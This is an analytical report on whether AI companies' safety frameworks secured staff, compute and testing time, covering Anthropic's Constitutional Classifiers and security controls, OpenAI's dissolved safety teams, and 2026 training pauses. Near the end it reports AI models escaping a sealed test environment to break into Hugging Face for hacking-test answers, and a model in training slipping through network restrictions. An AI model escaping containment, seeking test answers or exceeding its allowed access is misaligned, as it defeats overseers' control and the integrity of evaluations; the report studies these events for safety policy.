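Anthropic's main defence is Constitutional Classifiers, a set of language models that read what a user sends and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful content. Staff sort possible uses into prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable ones, have a model generate examples of each, and train the classifiers to tell them apart. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch.

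Karnofsky says researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because the RSP put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks. The dates are consistent with his account. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and said in its May 2024 reflections that it planned to scale up classifier research for ASL-3. The first paper on the classifiers followed in January 2025, and Anthropic deployed them that May. The 2024 text is useful evidence because Anthropic wrote it long before anyone had to defend version 3 of the policy.

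The filters also required work from people well beyond the research team. Staff had to decide which customers deserved exemptions and work with the outside platforms that offer Claude so that they ran the same filters. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people in many departments to coordinate this work. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal, only some teams would have cared about jailbreaks, and the defence would have been weak because so many things had to go right.

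When Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections, it also published a report explaining why it thought they were good enough. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that when someone later proposed changing the filters or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This gave the filter team some protection against small cuts, although nobody had promised it any resources.

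The filters now need much less computing. The first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reported that they required 23.7% more computing and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut refusals to 0.05% of real traffic, using a first check that takes very little computing and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%, which adds about $1 to every $100 spent on running the model, down from $24.

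The filters also seem to have become stronger. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the new system, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions. No attack worked on all eight. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in an earlier system in 695,000 attempts, and at that rate they should have found three or four in the new one. But if the attempts were independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if nothing had improved. Human testing is also no longer the hardest test, because Anthropic's automated attacker has beaten human testers' best efforts against the biological filters.

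The RSP probably had more influence on the first version of the filters than on the second. A company has good commercial reasons to cut a 24% compute overhead and to stop refusing harmless requests, regardless of its safety policy.

These results apply only where the filters were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors vetted them. Karnofsky published his account while the filters were still off on these platforms. Anthropic later had a model search the contractors' messages, and staff read the 62 flagged conversations that the company could not attribute to its own teams or to deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

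Anthropic had put a lot of effort into testing how well the filters resisted a determined attacker, and much less into checking that they were on everywhere. Its February Risk Report did not cover the contractor platforms. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it now thinks other such gaps are more likely. It corrected its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

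The August report did make the failure public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it did not have to.

Karnofsky is unsure whether the misuse defences merited "all of the energy and prioritization" they got. He concedes that the researchers might have done something better with their time, though he likes projects that produce something usable and says this one was fairly quick. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy required them anyway, because the company had to act unless it could show that a model was well below the threshold. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky said Anthropic still had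 no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The rule therefore directed a lot of effort to a risk nobody had managed to measure, although caution makes sense with biological weapons, where one mistake could kill a great many people.

### Security

Karnofsky thinks the RSP made Anthropic build up its security capacity faster and that this was good, but the published numbers complicate this account. In May 2024, Anthropic described a "surge of effort", with around 8% of employees working on security or related areas, and expected the share to grow. In its later ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic said that compliance would take roughly 5–10% of employees. In May 2025, it reported a share of 5.2% and said this fulfilled its commitment on resources.

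The share had therefore fallen, unless the company counted differently in the two years. The number of security staff would still have risen if the workforce had grown by more than about 54%, which is plausible for a company expanding as fast as Anthropic. But 5.2% is very close to the bottom of the range. In a company of 1,000 people, it would mean 52 security staff, two more than the minimum. The standard may have stopped the share from falling further, or leaders may have treated the bottom of the range as the target. It is impossible to tell which from a single figure. Anthropic's current policy contains no such range.

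The policy also affected what the security staff worked on. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, many of them standard practice at careful companies. For instance, anyone who wanted access to model weights now had to give a reason, use a physical security key and get a second person's approval.

The most unusual measure, and the one Karnofsky discusses most, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are large files, so a slow connection gives staff time to catch a thief. If the files took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them would take about 12 days. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them. It had already learned more about how data left its systems, because staff had to find the flows before they could limit them.

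Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack. An incident from spring 2026 illustrates his concern. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological filters running. Nobody took any weights, so the controls Anthropic had worked hardest on were irrelevant. Outsiders can't tell whether a different division of effort would have caught the flaw.

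Some routine work was also unfinished that summer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the report, notes that offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

Anthropic has since moved towards Karnofsky's view. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of ordinary security improvements by July 2027. It postponed its research into extreme security in May 2026 to do this work, and in October it added the physical security of data centres to the list. Karnofsky contributed to the Roadmap, so this is stronger evidence that he persuaded his colleagues, or agreed with them, than that he was right.

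He also describes confusion about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some staff thought it required protection even against technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that narrower standard even without the limits on data flow. The May 2025 amendment excluded these employees. By then, staff working to the stricter reading had already done some of the work, so the ambiguity may have left Anthropic more secure than a clear, modest target would have.

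### Preparing for ASL-4

Older versions of the RSP said little about what ASL-4 and ASL-5 would require. Karnofsky says staff generally took them to mean protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps also stopping those hackers from jailbreaking the models. These protections would be required once models could give serious help to state weapons programmes or dramatically speed up AI research. In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years.

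Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protections in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. The urgency behind the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or keep making gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Neither option gave a team leader a strong argument for hiring more people immediately.

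The requirement also made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of these thresholds, its own policy would have required it to stop or slow down. This explains why Karnofsky felt pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds.

Anthropic's public record offers some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a lower threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. But it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Staff therefore did much of the analysis that would have been required had Anthropic concluded that the model crossed the threshold. That is a better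 outcome than Karnofsky's description of the pressure might suggest.

Karnofsky's argument depends on what "unachievable" means. The protections were unachievable only if Anthropic kept developing models at its usual speed, and the old policy required it to stop in that case. Critics of the rewrite had valued the RSP for this requirement, and some said Anthropic employees had assured them that the company was bound by it. To these critics, the failed preparation shows that Anthropic was unwilling to stop as it had said it would. Karnofsky replies that pausing alone would have done little good, because at least some competitors would have treated it as an opportunity, and that evidence of danger would probably be too ambiguous to persuade governments to act. If he is right, the target was a mistake from the start; otherwise, Anthropic dropped it just as it was about to matter.

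The replacement is easier to meet. Anthropic now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of a model if the model could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than past pandemics. In May 2026 it also changed the RSP's threshold for novel weapons from models that "significantly help" such groups to models that can functionally substitute for scarce human experts. The Next Web notes that, according to the August Risk Report, Anthropic's models may already give these groups significant help but do not meet the new definition. Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to focus on substitution, but he worries about looking only at that route.

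### What makes a good target

Karnofsky thinks a public target should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. An ambitious target makes people do more than they otherwise would, and an achievable one lets them plan towards it. He compares this to running a race, where he would get a better time by trying to beat his own record than the world record. A robustly beneficial target still looks worth the effort after circumstances change, which matters because a public promise is awkward to drop.

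The original policy's drafters instead set its targets by asking what it would take to make the risk low. Karnofsky had assumed that companies would object to anything they couldn't do and would revise the policy if it proved unworkable. He had not expected people to treat the first version as a fixed promise. The table applies his three conditions to the cases he describes.

| Target | Ambitious? | Achievable? | Robustly beneficial? |
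|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences against jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, as it turned out | Unclear; weaker protection over more subjects might have been better |
| ASL-3 security, covering skilled insiders | Yes | Not in the time available | Unclear; ordinary security might have mattered more |
| ASL-3 security, leaving them out | Not very | Yes | Unclear, for the same reason |
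| ASL-4 protections | Yes | Not without a long pause or something close to it | He thinks not, if Anthropic had to slow down alone |

By his own account, none of the old targets clearly met all three conditions, and he has doubts about even the best one. The conditions are sensible advice, but he drew them from a handful of cases at one company after seeing how they turned out. The "achievable" condition is particularly hard to judge beforehand. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could build its automated jailbreak finder, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), yet it finished the tool early. The people who judge what is achievable also work for the company that would bear the cost, so they could easily set targets that are too easy.

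The conditions also favour work whose feasibility can be judged in advance. An engineer can often say whether a security improvement is feasible by next July, but exploratory researchers usually can't make that kind of forecast about their own work. Karnofsky says that much of the work on misaligned AI is exploratory and may not succeed.

As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic's Roadmap had five dated goals: two on policy, one on security, one on investigating misuse, and one on monitoring the company's internal AI development. None was under alignment. Anthropic had just retired its alignment goal, which included a regular check that training data matched the principles it sets for Claude. The check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Anthropic also did less testing of its alignment arguments than it had intended, and said it wanted to think more about which goals would be most useful.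 Alignment research continues there, but for now researchers who want more computing power can't cite a dated alignment goal to support their request.

### Would Anthropic have done it anyway?

A company with no safety framework would make the best comparison, but the closest published example is OpenAI, which had its own framework instead of the RSP. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also built a two-stage filter for biology, in which a fast model picks out conversations about the subject and a more expensive one examines them. By June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) had described emerging industry practices for this kind of safeguard. Similar promises may have produced similar filters, but it is equally possible that both companies would have built them without promising anything, because they were concerned about the danger or feared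 the scandal if a customer made a weapon. It is also impossible to compare how well the filters work in practice because, according to The Next Web, no rival had published anything like Anthropic's account of its own failures.

By 2026 Anthropic was willing to hold back a product until it had safeguards against a danger outside its list of core threats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* does not include cyberattacks on that list, which Mowshowitz finds odd. Yet when tests showed that Mythos 5 was much better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic kept it from general release until new safeguards were ready. It then released the same model with broader filters under the name Fable 5, as the report describes, while access to Mythos 5 remained by invitation only.

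This counts against the idea that only a formal threshold can get such work done. But by then Anthropic had a working filter, people who knew how to run it, and departments used to cooperating on it. Karnofsky had hoped the biological work would build skills the company could use against other threats. If it did, the RSP may have indirectly helped fund the cyber safeguards two years before they were needed.

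## Have teams doing required work outlasted exploratory teams?

OpenAI offers the best comparison because it has broken up or reorganised several safety teams under the same chief executive. Of the four teams in the table, only Preparedness mainly did work that a safety framework required. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

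| Team | Dates | Task | Required output | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | None | OpenAI dissolved it and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people |
| AGI Readiness | Start unclear; ended in late 2024 | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | None | OpenAI dissolved it when its leader resigned, and spread its staff and projects around the company |
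| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promote the company's mission | None | OpenAI disbanded it and moved its seven staff |
| Preparedness | 2023 to July 2026, or still running | Test models for catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them | Capability evaluations; evidence that safeguards work | The Financial Times says OpenAI disbanded it, which OpenAI denies; the work continues, divided by subject |

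### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

AI companies train their models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. This stops working if a model understands a subject much better than the people judging it. In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team with the goal of solving this problem within four years for AI far smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that it could catch them, which would also have required a lot of chips.

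OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That was more specific than any resource clause in its current frameworks or Anthropic's, but OpenAI did not explain how it would count the 20%. The promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's computing power as it acquired more chips. OpenAI also promised the compute for work on the problem rather than to the team itself, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work towards the 20%.

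The schedule was unclear too. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team, who said that nobody ever told its members whether they would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI could therefore have given the team anywhere from 1% to 20% of its July 2023 computing power in the first year and still said it was keeping its promise.

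Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the July 2023 compute total. The team's compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior staff routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

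The New Yorker published a more exact figure in April 2026. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told the magazine that the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. The four sources may overlap with Kahn's six, so the two articles may have fewer than ten separate sources between them.

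These numbers could be consistent with OpenAI keeping its commitment. If the 1–2% refers to OpenAI's compute at the time, and the total had grown 2.5 to 5 times since July 2023, the team was getting about 5 of the original 100 units, enough to satisfy the 5%-a-year reading. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it had until July 2027. But the New Yorker also reported that when Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said that, OpenAI was not simply waiting until the fourth year to provide the compute.

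The promise of compute was still useful to OpenAI because it gave researchers who might have left a reason to stay. Leike called the team "a pretty effective retention tool", and The New Yorker estimated that the compute might have been worth more than a billion dollars. OpenAI got the retention benefit in 2023, before it had to hand over many chips.

In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, as people might one day have to supervise AI smarter than they are. But one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike said when he resigned that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

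Kahn's six sources disagree about when the team's trouble getting compute started. In November 2023, Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of the sources said that access to compute got worse after this, and that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. The sixth said that the problems had existed from the beginning.

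If the five sources are right, the team may have suffered mainly because its most powerful member tried and failed to remove the chief executive, and a team that wrote mandatory risk reports might have suffered too. If the sixth source is right, exploratory research lost out even when one of the company's founders was running it, which is better evidence that it needs some other protection. Murati's reported remark that the commitment was never realistic fits the sixth source's account, because it implies that the problem predated the boardroom fight. The two accounts are compatible, since the team could have had too few resources from the start and then received even fewer.

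Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in the same week of May 2024. On 17 May, Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into the company's broader research efforts. The team had lasted ten months of a planned four years.

Some of the work continued. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, said some of the team's former members had moved to teams where they could do similar projects. But he also said that the number of people working on AGI safety across OpenAI had fallen within months from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and had left in April, so his count is an informed estimate. It also doesn't show that OpenAI cut the jobs, since he described people "individually giving up".

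In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the case for the merger with the main research arm more seriously than most critics did, but agreed that they had good reason to be sceptical. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people training the newest models can see problems earlier and may get their methods used more easily. But they also have to compete for chips with colleagues whose results appear in the next product.

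Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's criticism with a statement saying they wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn describes this as putting much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. This is the most direct evidence that OpenAI's leaders preferred the kind of work that frameworks require. It doesn't show that the framework caused the preference, since a company that sells models has plenty of other reasons to test them.

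Superalignment had a published compute commitment, a famous leader and a public deadline, but no release depended on its results. If the team fell six months behind, the next version of ChatGPT could still come out on time, so a product manager had no reason to give up chips for it. Nobody would have to explain a missed deadline for years.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The next two teams are weaker evidence because neither mainly did technical research. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024 after six years, and OpenAI dissolved his team at the same time. He said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and that he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI should do. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and some of the team's other projects went to Mission Alignment.

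OpenAI offered the remaining staff the chance to find other jobs in the company, as it had with Superalignment. Rosie Campbell testified in a trial in May 2026 that she looked but didn't see any that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Her testimony suggests that a company can dissolve a team without firing anyone and still lose people who joined to work on one particular problem, a loss that a headcount wouldn't show at first.

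Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI broke up the seven-person Mission Alignment team and moved its employees to other teams. Despite its name, the team's job was to promote the company's mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. Joshua Achiam, who led it, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and had left the company by August 2026. The case is weak evidence about alignment research, since a communications team with no product could easily have been disbanded too.

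### Preparedness

The leadership of OpenAI's Preparedness team was never stable. If doing required work protects a team, Preparedness should have been the safest of the four, because OpenAI could not follow its own framework without the team's test results.

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team in 2023. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning. The company described this as a bigger role within its research organisation, but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job looked far less prominent. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, but by April 2025 had stepped down to become what he described as an intern on a team that applied AI to healthcare.

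OpenAI said at the time that it had spread preparedness work across several teams and put all governance under its Safety Advisory Group. A similar arrangement drew public attention in 2026. But the company published the second version of its framework in the same week, and Candela had helped prepare it. The required work therefore continued, though outsiders could not easily tell who was running it.

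In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness. The organisation above him then changed. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July after two years in the post. His responsibilities had included the preparedness evaluations. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

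OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI gave responsibility for areas such as biology and cyberattacks to senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

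OpenAI denied the central claim of the Financial Times report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

The two sides agree that separate leaders handle separate risks and that the work continues. They disagree about whether these people still form a team. That could be just a dispute about a name, but it could also affect who notices a danger that involves more than one subject. For example, a model that is only moderately good at hacking and biology might still be able to break into a laboratory's systems and use what it found there. Somebody has to be responsible for considering such combinations. That is presumably Jain,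 but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety systems.

Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports Brockman's explanation that the company needed "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply. The Next Web gives a reason to take this seriously: engineers can ignore a central risk team's warnings, and many security departments have moved their experts into engineering teams to avoid this. But one source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among some staff that the company was not focused enough.

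The change mainly affects budgets by making them harder to see. When Preparedness was a separate team, its head could tell the chief executive that it had, say, 20 people and needed 30, and a journalist could find out if it had shrunk to 10. Once those people work in several departments, a manager can move a biologist onto a product for a month without anyone recording a cut to safety. This doesn't mean OpenAI has done so, and the reporting on the reorganisation gives no figures for staff or compute from before or after it.

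OpenAI's documents don't settle whether the team exists. In May 2026, two months before the reported breakup, OpenAI still named a Head of Preparedness in its Frontier Governance Framework, so it expected to have such a post. But the framework doesn't require the company to fill it.

The work has continued since August. OpenAI finished assessing Astra in September, and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* described how it contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them when staff use them, and protects against misuse after release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from each stage to the next. It therefore requires more work than before, whether or not a team called Preparedness is doing it.

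### What happened when the leaders left

Preparedness lasted about two and a half years even if the Financial Times is right, roughly three times as long as Superalignment. The lengths alone are weak evidence, but the teams also differed in what happened when they lost their leaders. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment within days of its leaders' resignations and dissolved AGI Readiness as Brundage left. Mission Alignment ended when Achiam took a new title. Preparedness survived the loss of both Mądry and Candela, though in a looser form after Candela, and the tests continued when Scandinaro moved.

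The requirement itself might explain the difference. An exploratory team often depends on one senior person who believes in its agenda and can get it chips. When that person leaves, other managers may see no reason to keep the team. If a team that tests models for their ability to help with biological weapons loses its leader, the company still has to test the next model, so it looks for a new leader or gives the job to another team.

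But leaders sometimes leave because they have learned that their team is about to close or will never get what it needs. Leike was already struggling to get compute before he resigned, so his departure may have been a result of the team's weakness, and OpenAI might soon have closed Superalignment even if he had stayed.

It is also unclear how much alignment research OpenAI lost by closing these teams. When the New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. This reply is poor evidence that nobody at OpenAI did such work, because Kokotajlo had described people doing it on other teams in 2024, and the representative may not have recognised the term.

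### Other companies

Anthropic's interpretability team is the clearest case of exploratory research that lasted without a mandate. It published its first major work on how language models compute their answers in December 2021, almost two years before Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Policy, so no framework could have protected it in those years. Its advantage was that Chris Olah, who led the research, was one of the company's founders, and that Amodei thought safety would eventually depend on interpretability.

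The later years are a weaker test. Amodei says the RSP made the team hire faster, and Anthropic now plans to use the team's tools on new models. The team may therefore be safer from cuts than it was in 2021, so its survival since then fits both explanations.

At Google DeepMind, a team that did both exploratory research and required work grew for a while. Rohin Shah and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that the company's main team for technical work on extreme AI risks had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Together, those increases made the team about 90% larger (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90). It included researchers on interpretability and on supervising very capable AI, and the people who ran the dangerous-capability tests for the Frontier Safety Framework. Shah and colleagues did not say how much each group grew, so the testing group could account for much of the increase. But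 the 2023 growth came before Google DeepMind published the framework in May 2024.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers also survived a disappointing result. In March 2025, they announced that they would put less effort into sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's activity into recognisable concepts. Simpler methods had worked better for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The group moved on to other approaches. A manager could have used that result as an excuse to cut the team, and no framework required the company to keep funding the research. Like Anthropic's researchers, the wider team had a powerful supporter in Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who was its executive sponsor.

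These cases count against the idea that exploratory teams need a requirement to survive, but they are consistent with such teams needing either a requirement or a supporter near the top of the company. Superalignment had Sutskever's support and disbanded after he lost his influence. This is uncomfortable for researchers, whose budget can depend on one executive's career.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows that a framework can coexist with a tiny safety staff. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller version that August. The Washington Post reported in early 2026 that its safety team had consisted of only two or three people for most of 2025, while rivals had dozens. The report came out during a scandal over sexualised images that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had made of real people.

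What xAI's framework requires helps to explain how so few people could be enough to comply with it. For several risks, the company set itself a target score on an automated test. For instance, Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions and lie less than half the time on an honesty benchmark. One engineer can run such tests in an afternoon. Anthropic's Risk Reports contain far more than a score, and somebody has to defend their argument to outside reviewers. What a company must produce under its framework probably affects staffing much more than whether it has a framework.

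This comparison also has limits. xAI was younger than its rivals and grew extremely fast, and Musk had strong views about what its models should refuse. The number also covers only the safety team. Engineers elsewhere in the company may have built filters or run tests, just as Anthropic's capabilities researchers helped test Claude 3.

### Why these cases cannot settle the cause

Only one of the four OpenAI teams, Preparedness, did mainly required work. Even if requirements made no difference, it would have had a one-in-four chance of lasting the longest. It also isn't certain that Preparedness did last the longest, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when AGI Readiness started.

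The teams also differed in ways unrelated to requirements. Superalignment's leader had tried to remove the chief executive. Brundage wanted to work outside the company. Preparedness tested models that OpenAI was about to sell, and those tests would have been useful without any framework, because a customer or a government might ask whether a model was safe. OpenAI's history has no clear example of a team whose work was required but of little practical use, or useful but not required, so we can't separate the effect of the requirement from the effect of usefulness.

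OpenAI also reorganises often. The Next Web cites a count of twelve executives who had left in 2026 by August. Altman was telling staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT before a planned IPO, and the company had shut down Sora, its video-generation app. If OpenAI breaks up product teams as often as safety teams, the fate of Superalignment is better evidence of how often the company reorganises than of how it treats alignment research. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two.

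The available cases are also a biased sample. The press reports heavily on teams that collapse after a public resignation but rarely on teams that keep their staff and chips for years. Journalists also follow OpenAI more closely than most of its rivals. Exploratory teams may therefore be more secure than they appear from the famous examples, or they may be shrinking unnoticed inside larger departments.

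Following one team before and after its work became required would be more informative. Anthropic's interpretability team is the closest example. It had published work for nearly two years before the RSP and hired faster after it. But Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic the same month the policy came out, so the team might have grown quickly anyway.

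## Does required work get enough time and compute before a release?

A safety team can keep all its staff and still lack the time or compute to do its job properly. OpenAI's testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, before the company had a safety framework. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, when the framework was five months old. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the framework's tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet its launch date. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but that the company was rethinking how it did them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

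On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was now giving testers only days to test its models. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testers had less time and fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, and one called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

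OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation can save a lot of time. Anthropic's jailbreak finder later did in a day or two what had taken people weeks. But more chips can't speed up a trial that measures how much a model helps volunteers in a laboratory, and testers need time to work out what a surprising result means. Going from six months to under a week cuts testing time by more than 95%, and it is hard to believe that automation made up for all of it. The second version of OpenAI's framework, published four days after the report, set no minimum number of days for testing.

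The lapses Anthropic and Google have acknowledged are smaller. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024 and admitted that some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. It thought these lapses had posed minimal risk. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, until mid-April. It said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety, in which case only the report was late.

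### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI, by contrast, immediately halted some of its research after two of its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, had escaped from a sealed-off test environment and were looking for the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

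On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, the company disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to strengthen their research systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend monitoring. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

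OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. After the 7 August finding, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though this varies a lot between jobs. Inference means running a model to get its output, rather than training it. If a company had 100 units of compute and used 30 for monitored inference, monitoring would take another 6 units, or 6% of the total. This 20% is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised for superalignment in 2023.

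OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), so it has to supply the chips itself, and it was short of them. By 11 September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI could have used the monitoring chips to serve the customers it was turning away, which makes the monitoring a more convincing sign of its priorities than it would have been at a company with spare chips.

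Another pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would not resume training the model. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with most uses of them that involved tools. The pause gave security staff more time, but testers lost time because evaluations stopped too. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

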